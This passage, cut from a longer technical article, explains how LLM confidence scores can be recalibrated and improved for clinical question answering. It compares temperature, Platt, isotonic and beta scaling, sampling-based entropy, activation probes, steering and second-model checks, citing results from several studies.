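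A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives log-odds of 1.47, which lowers the confidence to 0.81. A temperature of 3 lowers it to 0.73. Temperatures above 1 move every confidence towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move it further away.

If the model gives a score *z<sub>k</sub>* to each of several options, the temperature divides all of them before they become probabilities:

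$$P_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* is usually the value that minimises the log loss on the marked questions, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes. The log loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct option. Shen instead chose the *T* that gave the lowest ECE.

Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence score from above 0.5 to below it, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive number leaves them positive. Shen proved that no temperature can calibrate a model whose confidence is always above 0.5 and whose accuracy is below it. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of the science questions, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below about 0.245. The best temperature reduced its ECE from 0.687 to only 0.262. This limit affected eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

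Platt scaling adds a shift, *b*:

$$c_{\text{new}}=\sigma\bigl(a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(c)+b\bigr)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling in which *b* is 0 and *a* is 1/*T*. The shift *b* lets a confidence move from one side of 0.5 to the other. For example, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −2.57, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.25. Platt scaling reduced Gemma3-1B's ECE to 0.030.

Platt scaling improved calibration in all but one case, although Shen reports an improvement in every case. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, where Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.023 to 0.033. Temperature scaling beat Platt scaling in six of the 22 cases, mostly by small margins. Fitting a scaling map on 200 questions introduces some error, which matters more when the scores are already well calibrated.

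When a question has several answer options, matrix scaling lets each option's score influence every other option's score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that this method typically overfits unless the set of marked questions is large. For five options, it has 30 numbers to fit, compared with one for temperature scaling.

### Histogram binning, isotonic regression and beta calibration

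Histogram binning sorts the marked answers into bins by confidence and replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy observed there, without assuming a formula. If answers with 90% to 100% confidence were right 72% of the time, each gets a new score of 72%. The observed accuracy is imprecise when a bin holds few answers. Two hundred questions spread evenly over ten bins leave 20 in each, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 20 answers has a margin of error of about 18 points. Stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale, so some bins will have far fewer than 20 answers.

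Isotonic regression also produces steps, but the new confidence never falls as the raw confidence rises. Suppose a model's answers at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% confidence were right 60%, 75%, 65% and 90% of the time, with equal numbers of answers at each level. Accuracy drops between 85% and 90% confidence, so isotonic regression merges these two levels and gives both their average accuracy, 70%.

Beta calibration returns to a formula, with separate weights for the two parts of the log-odds:

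$$c_{\text{new}}=\sigma\bigl(a\ln c-b\ln(1-c)+m\bigr),\qquad a,b\ge 0$$

When *a* and *b* are equal, this is Platt scaling. When they differ, the curve can bend differently near 0 and near 1, which helps if a model's scores cluster there.

No rescaling method is best in every case. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that histogram binning and isotonic regression came within 0.01 to 0.02 of Platt scaling's ECE, while temperature scaling's could be worse by as much as 0.19. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which uses the rescaled score to choose hedging phrases for an answer, also found Platt scaling the most consistent.

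### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC depends only on which answer in each right-and-wrong pair has the higher confidence. If *g* is a strictly increasing map, then

$$g(c_{\text{right}})>g(c_{\text{wrong}})\quad\text{exactly when}\quad c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}}$$

Tied scores also stay tied, so every pair counts as it did before and the AUROC cannot change. In Shen's results, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B on science questions from 0.229 to 0.015, which is close to perfect, but left its AUROC at 0.554. A clinic with time to check the 40 least confident answers out of 100 would check the same 40 with or without the scaling.

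*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found the same effect with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Raising the temperature lowered the ECE and Brier score of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but barely changed its AUROC. The model's wrong answers also stayed wrong, since temperature does not change which option has the highest score.

Rescaling can bring the reliability term of the Brier score close to zero, but it cannot raise the resolution term. For GPT-4o's stated confidence on the gastroenterology questions, a good rescaling would lower the Brier score from 0.208 to 0.192, the score for a constant confidence, or slightly below. It could not go much lower because the AUROC is about 0.60.

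Rescaling changes which answers fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose a clinic checks every answer with a confidence below 80%. An answer with a raw confidence of 95% goes unchecked, but if rescaling lowers that to 73%, someone checks it. If a model gives almost every answer a confidence of 90% or more, rescaling could take the clinic from checking hardly any answers to checking most of them.

Isotonic regression is an exception to the rule about ranking, because it can merge different confidence levels into ties. In Shen's tests it reduced an average of 20.2 confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, which leaves a model like Model B. These mergers cannot lower the AUROC on the questions used for fitting, since they only join levels whose order was wrong, but they can lower it on new questions, because the order may have been wrong only by chance.

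Histogram binning can reverse the order of two confidence levels if the higher bin has the lower accuracy. Platt scaling would reverse the whole ranking if the slope *a* were negative, but it was positive in all of Shen's cases.

When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can also slightly change how they rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives 61% to its preferred option on one question and 13% to each of the other three. On a second question, it gives 55% to one option, 45% to another and almost nothing to the rest. The model is more confident on the first question, but a temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 42% and 53%, making it more confident on the second. The preferred option on each question does not change.

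The more useful exception is to add new information, such as the question's specialty. In the earlier example, Model B is right 90% of the time in dermatology and 50% in preventive medicine, and a single map cannot raise its AUROC above 0.5. Separate maps would assign confidences of 90% and 50% to answers in the two specialties, which would raise the AUROC to 0.74. Each map is still increasing, but the combined ranking now uses the specialty as well as the score. This requires a set of marked questions for every specialty.

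### Which score to start from

Rescaling preserves the ranking of the original scores, so the choice of score matters more than the choice of rescaling function. Bentegeac and colleagues compared the two scores available from a single answer, the model's stated confidence and the token probability of the chosen letter, on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
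|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Token probability was better than stated confidence in every model. The abstract gives its range as 0.71 to 0.87, but the figure for GPT-3.5 was 0.70. For GPT-4o, the paper's figures imply that checking the 28% of answers below the best token-probability cut-off would have caught 87% of the errors, while using stated confidence would have meant checking 38% of answers to catch 74%. Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to judge it, so both results are somewhat better than they would be on new questions.

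The Brier scores for token probability and stated confidence were closer. GPT-4o scored 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. Across the nine models, scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.35 with token probability and from 0.10 to 0.42 with stated confidence. Token probabilities were still too high, typically between 93% and 100%, which offset some of the benefit of their better ranking. Recalibration could remove that part of the error, but the study did not try it.

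The advantage was smaller in some settings. On questions from mainland China's licensing examination, token probability had an AUROC of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. For Llama 3.1-70b, a measure that combined the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the probability of the answer letter alone. The reply consisted mostly of a fixed template, whose words carry little information about the diagnosis.

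*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* ranked the methods differently. It tested 80 models, including some that reason before answering, on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark that covers many subjects. Confidence read from the wording of an answer, such as its hedges, consistently did better than token probability.

Long reasoning is one situation in which token probability can mislead. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for the letter straight away, so its probability reflected the model's hesitation between the options. A reasoning model first writes out its thinking, often for pages, and the probability of the final letter then depends on that text. If the reasoning ends with "so the diagnosis is appendicitis", the matching letter is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the steps before it were. The uncertainty that matters is spread over all the lines of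 reasoning *r* that the model might have written:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\sum_{r}P(r\mid\text{question})\;P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},r)$$

Suppose a model diagnoses appendicitis in six runs out of ten and gastroenteritis in the other four, and each run gives its answer a token probability of 99%. The model's overall probability for appendicitis is about 60%, but a single run shows 99%. Rescaling can't separate this case from one where every run gives the same diagnosis, because both start with a score of 99% and rescaling changes them by the same amount. Running the model several times and measuring how often the answers agree can separate them.

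The other obstacle is access to the model's token probabilities. A user who runs an open model such as Llama can always read them, but with a commercial model, access depends on what the provider's programming interface returns. OpenAI's interface returned them for GPT-4o in January 2026, when Bigan and Dufour used them for the clinical predictions described below.

### Results on biomedical tasks and patient data

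*A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* tested nine models on 13 biomedical datasets, with tasks such as finding the patient group and treatment in a trial report. It used a version of ECE that gives credit for partly correct answers. Before recalibration, the average calibration error ranged from 23.9% to 46.6% depending on the task. The average was 42.0% for the confidence models stated and 27.3% for confidence based on agreement between samples. After isotonic regression or histogram binning, the best averages were between 0.1% and 4.1%.

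That is a large improvement in calibration, but as with Model B, even an error of 0.1% does not show that the new scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

Bigan and Dufour asked whether recalibration would lead to better decisions about patients. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (2026), they had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B predict whether a patient with sepsis would die within 30 days, whether a gastric cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and which of two subtypes of acute leukaemia a patient had. The prompt contained 10, 20 or 50 example patients with their outcomes, followed by one new patient. They used the token probability of the reply, such as "dies" or "survives", as the risk estimate. These were probabilities of an outcome rather than of being right, but the same recalibration maps apply.

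Both models ranked patients well, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94 with only ten examples. They generally did better than conventional machine learning when there were fewer than 50 examples. But their raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling and beta calibration all brought the Brier scores to about the level of the best conventional methods.

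Bigan and Dufour then calculated net benefit, which measures the value of acting on a prediction. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above a threshold *t* helps the true positives and treats the false positives for nothing:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 10% means the doctor would accept treating nine patients needlessly to treat one who needs it, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. The study averaged net benefit over a plausible range of thresholds for each disease, such as 5% to 30% for death from sepsis.

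Isotonic and beta calibration gave clearly better net benefit than Platt scaling. For gastric cancer and leukaemia, Platt scaling gave a lower net benefit than no recalibration, because it squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow range, which for gastric cancer was centred on 50%. If every patient's estimated risk is between 45% and 55%, a doctor who treats patients above a 35% risk will treat everyone, even though the patients are still ranked correctly by risk. The problem did not show up in the Brier score, because estimates close to the average risk are never badly wrong.

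Bigan and Dufour preferred beta calibration because isotonic regression produced ties that slightly lowered AUROC. They had at most 50 patients to fit each map, and the calibration curves varied considerably from one set of example patients to another. Such small samples may partly explain why Platt scaling failed here. Its failure is still a reason to check a recalibrated score at the thresholds doctors will use, and not only by its average error.

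### When the hospital, the questions or the model changes

A rescaling map records how accurate one model was at each level of confidence on one set of questions. If answers given with 95% confidence were right 81% of the time, the map turns 95% into 81%. At a hospital with harder cases, where such answers are right only 60% of the time, the map still gives 81%, and readers can't tell from the score that it is too high.

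The right correction can differ greatly between question sets. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions, which leaves a stated confidence of 95% at 95%, and 8.94 on the questions about misconceptions, which lowers it to 58%. Accuracy also differs between medical specialties, so a single correction for all of medicine will leave confidence too high in the hardest specialties.

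A new model version can need a correction in the opposite direction. On Omar and colleagues' licensing questions, GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points. A hospital that had been subtracting 18 points to correct GPT-4's overconfidence, and continued after switching to GPT-4o, would have increased that underconfidence to 29 points. A new prompt may also require a new correction.

The clearest tests of temperature scaling across hospitals come from image models, where the method is the same. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten, 2026) trained three classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from an Indian hospital, fitted the temperatures there, and applied them unchanged to photographs from a French one. ECE was between 0.014 and 0.022 on the Indian images and between 0.086 and 0.149 on the French ones. The French patients had less disease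 (26% of images needed referral, against 41%), and the cameras were different. Discrimination also fell, from an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all three classifiers to between 0.70 and 0.92, and no rescaling would have restored it.

Rescaling with a temperature fitted on different data can make errors more dangerous by raising the model's confidence in them. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and used them on another. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved slightly at best, while confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of model and disease. The models had been underconfident on the first collection, so the fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The paper recommends reporting the average confidence of wrong predictions alongside ECE.

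Choosing the method that worked best on familiar data doesn't solve the problem. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on medical models that combine images and language, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. Across 30 such comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, so a method's rank on familiar data was almost no help in predicting its rank on new data.

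Even a change of wording can make a confidence score less reliable. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict from four language models' internal activity whether the models' answers to medical questions were right. The probes were trained on questions with textbook wording, and their AUROC was 0.095 lower on average in three other writing styles. The drop was largest for clinical notes, the style closest to what a hospital would give a model. A shift like this damages the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the overall confidence level, so a new rescaling map would repair only part of the damage.

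*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) suggests that a fixed model may always need a new temperature for each dataset. It proposes training the temperature and the model's weights together to try to find a model for which one temperature works on every dataset. This loses the main advantage of recalibration, that it needs no access to the weights.

It is simpler to refit the map on local questions whenever the hospital, prompt or model changes, but a clinician has to mark every answer. Two hundred marked answers would estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about six points, which is enough to detect a map that is wrong by 20 points. Estimates for a single specialty, or for the few answers with low confidence, would be much less precise.

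## Getting a better signal without retraining

Rescaling a model's confidence scores leaves its answers ranked in the same order, so a clinic that wants to find more errors needs new information about each answer. Without changing the model's weights, the clinic can ask the same question again, change how it asks for confidence, measure activity inside the network, or consult a second model.

### Asking the same question many times

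Sample agreement uses only the most common answer. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the other answers are spread. To calculate it, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the answers in each of the *K* groups:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Suppose ten runs of the stomach pain question produce six diagnoses of appendicitis, three of gastroenteritis and one of urinary tract infection. The entropy is

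$$H=0.6\times 0.737+0.3\times 1.737+0.1\times 3.322=1.30\ \text{bits}$$

The entropy of the ten answers would be 0 bits if they all agreed and 3.32 bits if they all differed. Sample agreement is 60% because six of the ten answers are appendicitis, and it would still be 60% if the other four were all gastroenteritis. The entropy would then fall to 0.97 bits, because there would be only two different diagnoses among the answers.

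Grouping answers by meaning matters a great deal. If the six appendicitis answers came in three wordings, two of each, and a program treated each wording as a separate diagnosis, the entropy would rise to 2.25 and the model would look much less certain than it is. A common automatic test puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Multiple-choice answers can simply be grouped by the letter of the chosen option.

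### Clinical tests of repeated sampling

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) describes an earlier study of diagnosis and treatment questions in which sample agreement had better discrimination and calibration than either stated confidence or token probability, although its calibration was still imperfect. The models in that study are now old.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had images, a line or two of clinical text and five possible answers. Each model answered every case 20 times and gave a percentage confidence each time.

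The team turned entropy into a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the highest value possible for five options:

$$\text{entropy score}=1-\frac{H}{\log_2 5}$$

The ten answers in the example above would score 0.44. Han and colleagues also devised a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that produced a given answer by the mean confidence stated in those runs. An answer produced in 12 of 20 runs, with a mean confidence of 80%, scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

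| Model | Measure | Stated confidence, first answer | Sample agreement | Entropy score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ECE | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5 | AUROC | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | ECE | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.266 | 0.192 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | AUROC | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.676 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ECE | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.122 |
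| Gemini 3 Pro | AUROC | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.779 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.356 |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.629 |

Repeated sampling helped Gemini 3 Pro most. The confidence the model stated with its first answer was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while agreement among its repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.790. The gain was small for GPT-5, and agreement did slightly worse than stated confidence for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With only 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.1, so only the Gemini result is clear.

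The entropy score had a lower ECE than sample agreement in every model but nearly the same AUROC, so most of the difference is in scale. If 18 of 20 runs give one answer and two give another, agreement is 90% and the entropy score is 80%. Lower scores reduce the calibration error of an overconfident model. The combined score benefits in the same way because it is the product of two numbers below 1. Recalibration could have produced that part of the improvement. The combined score's AUROC was at most 0.05 higher than that of agreement, and the team devised the score after collecting the data, so it needs testing on other cases.

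Twenty runs are slow and expensive with models that reason at length. One run of GPT-5 took 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens per case, while twenty took 29 minutes and about 128,000 tokens, though a few stalled requests inflated the time. Sending the requests simultaneously would shorten the wait but not reduce the bill. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results.

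### Differences between specialties and a cheaper signal

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options reordered each time, so a habit of choosing option C would show up as disagreement among its answers. Semantic entropy performed best overall among the scores they compared. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC but some of the worst calibration.

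The signal's usefulness depended heavily on the subject. In a separate test of GPT-4.1, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology, 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.50 in speech-language pathology. Repeated sampling therefore gave no useful warning in speech-language pathology, the specialty where the model was wrong most often. It answered only 31% of those questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

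To avoid running a model ten times, Testoni and Calixto looked for signs of doubt in a single run. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the written reasoning of two models. They fitted a linear formula to these counts using 40% of the questions put to the models, along with the known answers, and tested it on the rest.

For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the formula's AUROC on the common specialties was 0.793, well above the 0.686 of the better token-probability score and not far below semantic entropy's 0.837. But for s1.1-32B, it was 0.769, no better than the token-probability score (0.773) and clearly below semantic entropy (0.861). The formula had the lowest ECE in both models, at 0.014 and 0.039, but it had an advantage because fitting it to marked answers also recalibrated it, and the other scores were not recalibrated.

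Longer reasoning was associated with more errors in both models. After adjusting for the other two counts in the formula, more frequent use of the word "wait" was associated with more errors in DeepSeek-R1-70B but slightly fewer in s1.1-32B, so a hospital would have to refit the formula for each model.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer in every run on 12 of them, those 12 errors have perfect agreement and zero entropy. A clinic that checks only answers that vary between runs will miss all 12.

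Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the model's default answer and 15 sampled answers, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

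The team tested four models on two sets of science and trivia questions and measured how well several signals separated right answers from each kind of error. One of the signals, P(True), is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The probes in this test were small neural networks trained on the model's internal activity.

| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
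|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy does no better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, almost by definition. These errors have the highest possible agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with them. If 80% of the right answers also have perfect agreement, 80% of the pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.40.

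The same weakness appeared on clinical questions that Kim and colleagues designed to mislead models. Confidence based on either entropy or simple agreement was too high for o1, Gemini and two DeepSeek models, and smaller models were even more overconfident. A misleading question can push a model towards the same wrong answer in every run.

### Presenting the answer as someone else's

A model's stated confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with one of the four options filled in as the answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct, and repeated this for every option.

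The models gave higher confidence to an answer presented as their own. The average difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 points with a stated percentage and 27 points with verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points and ECE gaps of 0.077, 0.087 and 0.113. The confidence gap varied between models. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was 11 points with P(True) but only two or three with the other two methods.

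Exactly one of the four options is right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the answers came from the user, it was between 135% and 243%, which is better but still far too high. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open factual questions, so it isn't caused by listing the options.

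Models are more confident in an answer they gave themselves than in the same answer from a user, even though chatbots tend to agree with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that it is right. They propose copying the answer into a new user message and asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This takes one extra request and works with any chatbot.

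The remedy lowers confidence, but the study reports no AUROC, so it's unknown whether the remedy also helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The test favours lower confidence because three of the four options are always wrong. In practice a model judges only the option it chose, which is right much more often. A model that was already underconfident could therefore become more so. The wording also changed slightly between the two versions, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the position of the answer may not account for the whole effect.

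### Estimating correctness from the network's activity

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. To build one, researchers record the activations *h<sub>i</sub>* for many questions, along with the share *y<sub>i</sub>* of runs in which the model answered correctly. They then choose the weights *w* and a constant *b* that best predict that share:

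$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i\bigl(y_i-w\cdot h_i-b\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small so that the probe does not fit chance patterns. For a new question, *w*·*h* + *b* estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built such probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each question 50 times to measure the model's accuracy on it. When they grouped questions by accuracy, the Qwen2.5-7B probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The probe used activations from the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

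They trained a second probe to predict the confidence that the model would state. The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine between two directions shows how closely they align:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Random directions in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular, so the two signals are almost unrelated. In a stricter test, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the activations still predicted stated confidence 96% to 99% as well as before.

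The network therefore contains information about its likely accuracy that hardly affects the confidence it states. The prompt can make this worse. When Qwen2.5-7B rated its confidence without solving the problem, a related measure of alignment reached +0.26. When it had to give a rating and a solution in the same reply, the measure fell as low as −0.63, meaning that higher stated confidence went with activity typical of wrong answers.

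### Changing stated confidence from inside

Miao and Ungar used the probe to correct the confidence that the model states. From replies with high and low confidence on the same questions, they calculated a direction *v* that raises or lowers the stated number. While the model is stating its confidence, they add a multiple of *v* to its activations:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha v$$

They choose *α* separately for each question, so that the stated confidence matches the probe's estimate. This is called steering.

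Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, instead looked for the parts of the network that push stated confidence up. They took conversations in which a model had given a wrong answer with high confidence and copied each one, replacing the wrong answer with the correct one. Comparing the activations in the two versions pointed to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Many of the ten most important components were the same for all three question sets. During the confidence step, they took the average difference between the two versions for each of these components, multiplied it by a fixed strength, and subtracted the result from the component's activation.

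| Steering method | Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for each question | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Adjusted for each question | Mistral-7B | MATH | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Adjusted for each question | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 0.360 | 0.107 |
| Ten components, fixed strength | Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Ten components, fixed strength | Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
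| Ten components, fixed strength | Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |
| Ten components, fixed strength | Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
| Ten components, fixed strength | Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |

MATH contains mathematics problems, PopQA contains short factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The fixed-strength figures are the best of several strengths that Zhao and colleagues tried. They also tested ablation, which replaces a component's activity with an average value. Ablation was less dependable, cutting Llama-3.2-3B's ECE to 0.018 on PopQA but only to 0.166 on MMLU.

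The figures for the two methods are not directly comparable, because Miao and Ungar averaged 50 statements of confidence per question and compared the average with accuracy over 50 runs. This removes much of the randomness in a single answer. Their probe produces a calibrated estimate before the steering begins, and a clinic could display that number, so steering is useful only if the model itself has to state it.

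Lowering confidence through the ten components is closer to recalibration than to a new signal. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with a different wrong answer, the internal measure of confidence fell by 7.7, almost as much as the 8.5 it fell when they inserted the right one. The components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, which fits the finding that models favour their own answers.

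On the MMLU questions, the best steering gave Qwen2.5-3B a Brier score of 0.263. That is worse than the 0.234 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 62.5%, which was its accuracy on those questions. Platt scaling, which needs no access to the network's activity, gave a lower ECE than either intervention in all four combinations of model and question set that the team compared.

### Asking a second model

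A different model may not make the same mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, pass the question and the first model's answer through a second model and record the probability *q<sub>t</sub>* that the second model gives to each of the answer's *T* tokens. From these they calculate a perplexity:

$$\text{cross-model perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t\right)$$

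If the answer is a single letter and the second model gives it a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. If the probability is 0.05, the perplexity is 20, a sign that the answer may be wrong. The second model doesn't have to write anything, so it needs only one pass.

On MMLU, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of small open models, compared with 0.59 for the uncertainty in the first model's own token probabilities. It was better in 12 of the 15 pairs. The largest gains came when the first model's own signal was close to chance. With OLMo-7B answering and Qwen2.5-7B checking, AUROC rose from 0.503 to 0.896.

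Qwen2.5-7B was also the more accurate model of that pair, at 72% against 56%, so one could use its answers instead. But across the MMLU pairs, Gorbett and Jana found no link between the gap in accuracy and the AUROC, so a checker need not be much stronger than the model it checks. On trivia questions that came with a source text, the checker's advantage sometimes disappeared. Llama-3-8B's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885 there, compared with 0.772 for Qwen2.5-7B's.

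Another approach is to have several models answer the same question and measure how much their answers differ in meaning. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds this measure to the entropy of one model's repeated answers. The paper reports that the sum beats repeated sampling alone across many models and datasets. The method requires only the text of the answers.

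The main objection is that models trained on similar data or built in similar ways may share errors. If all the models in a group have learned the same outdated dose, they will agree on it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* acknowledges that in such cases, disagreement between models understates the real uncertainty.

In one comparison, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues also varied the second model in their combined probe. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a large model from the same family raised this to 0.869, and adding one from a different family raised it to 0.879. The second model's size mattered more than its family. These were science questions,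 though, and models could share far more medical errors when those errors come from a widely repeated misconception.

### Cost, access and gains compared

| Method | Extra cost per question | Access needed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | About ten full answers | Text of the answers | −0.04 to +0.26 over stated confidence, on ultrasound cases |
| Answer presented as the user's | One short request | Text of the answers | Not reported |
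| Probe (small neural network) | Almost none once trained | Model's activations, and questions with known answers | +0.05 to +0.37 over token probability, on science and trivia |
| Second model's perplexity | One pass through the second model | Second model's token probabilities | +0.14 on average over the first model's own uncertainty, on MMLU |

These gains can't be used to rank the methods because they were measured against different baselines and on different questions. Tan and colleagues' comparison is fairer because it uses the same models and questions throughout. In that comparison, probes roughly matched or beat semantic entropy on inconsistent errors and did far better on self-consistent ones. But a probe needs access to the network's activations, which rules out commercial models such as GPT-5. It can also lose accuracy when the writing style changes, as happened when researchers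 moved probes from textbook wording to clinical notes.

A hospital that uses a commercial model can still have a second model check its answers. The checker needs only the text of each answer, which it reads in a single pass, so the hospital could run an open model on its own computers. Gorbett and Jana estimate that methods that have a model write further answers, such as semantic entropy, take ten to a hundred times as much computation as this single pass, although they generally rank answers better. A hospital could run the single-pass check on every answer and use repeated sampling only for the doubtful ones. This would still miss answers on which both models are confidently wrong, and the tests on small open models don't show how common those would be in a clinic.

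## Training a model to report how likely it is to be right

Confidence training changes a model's weights so that a single reply includes a useful estimate of how likely it is to be right, without repeated runs, a probe or a second model. Developers can give the model examples of accurate confidence to imitate, or they can reward accurate confidence during reinforcement learning. Either way, they are partly repairing the effects of earlier training.

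### How ordinary training produces overconfidence

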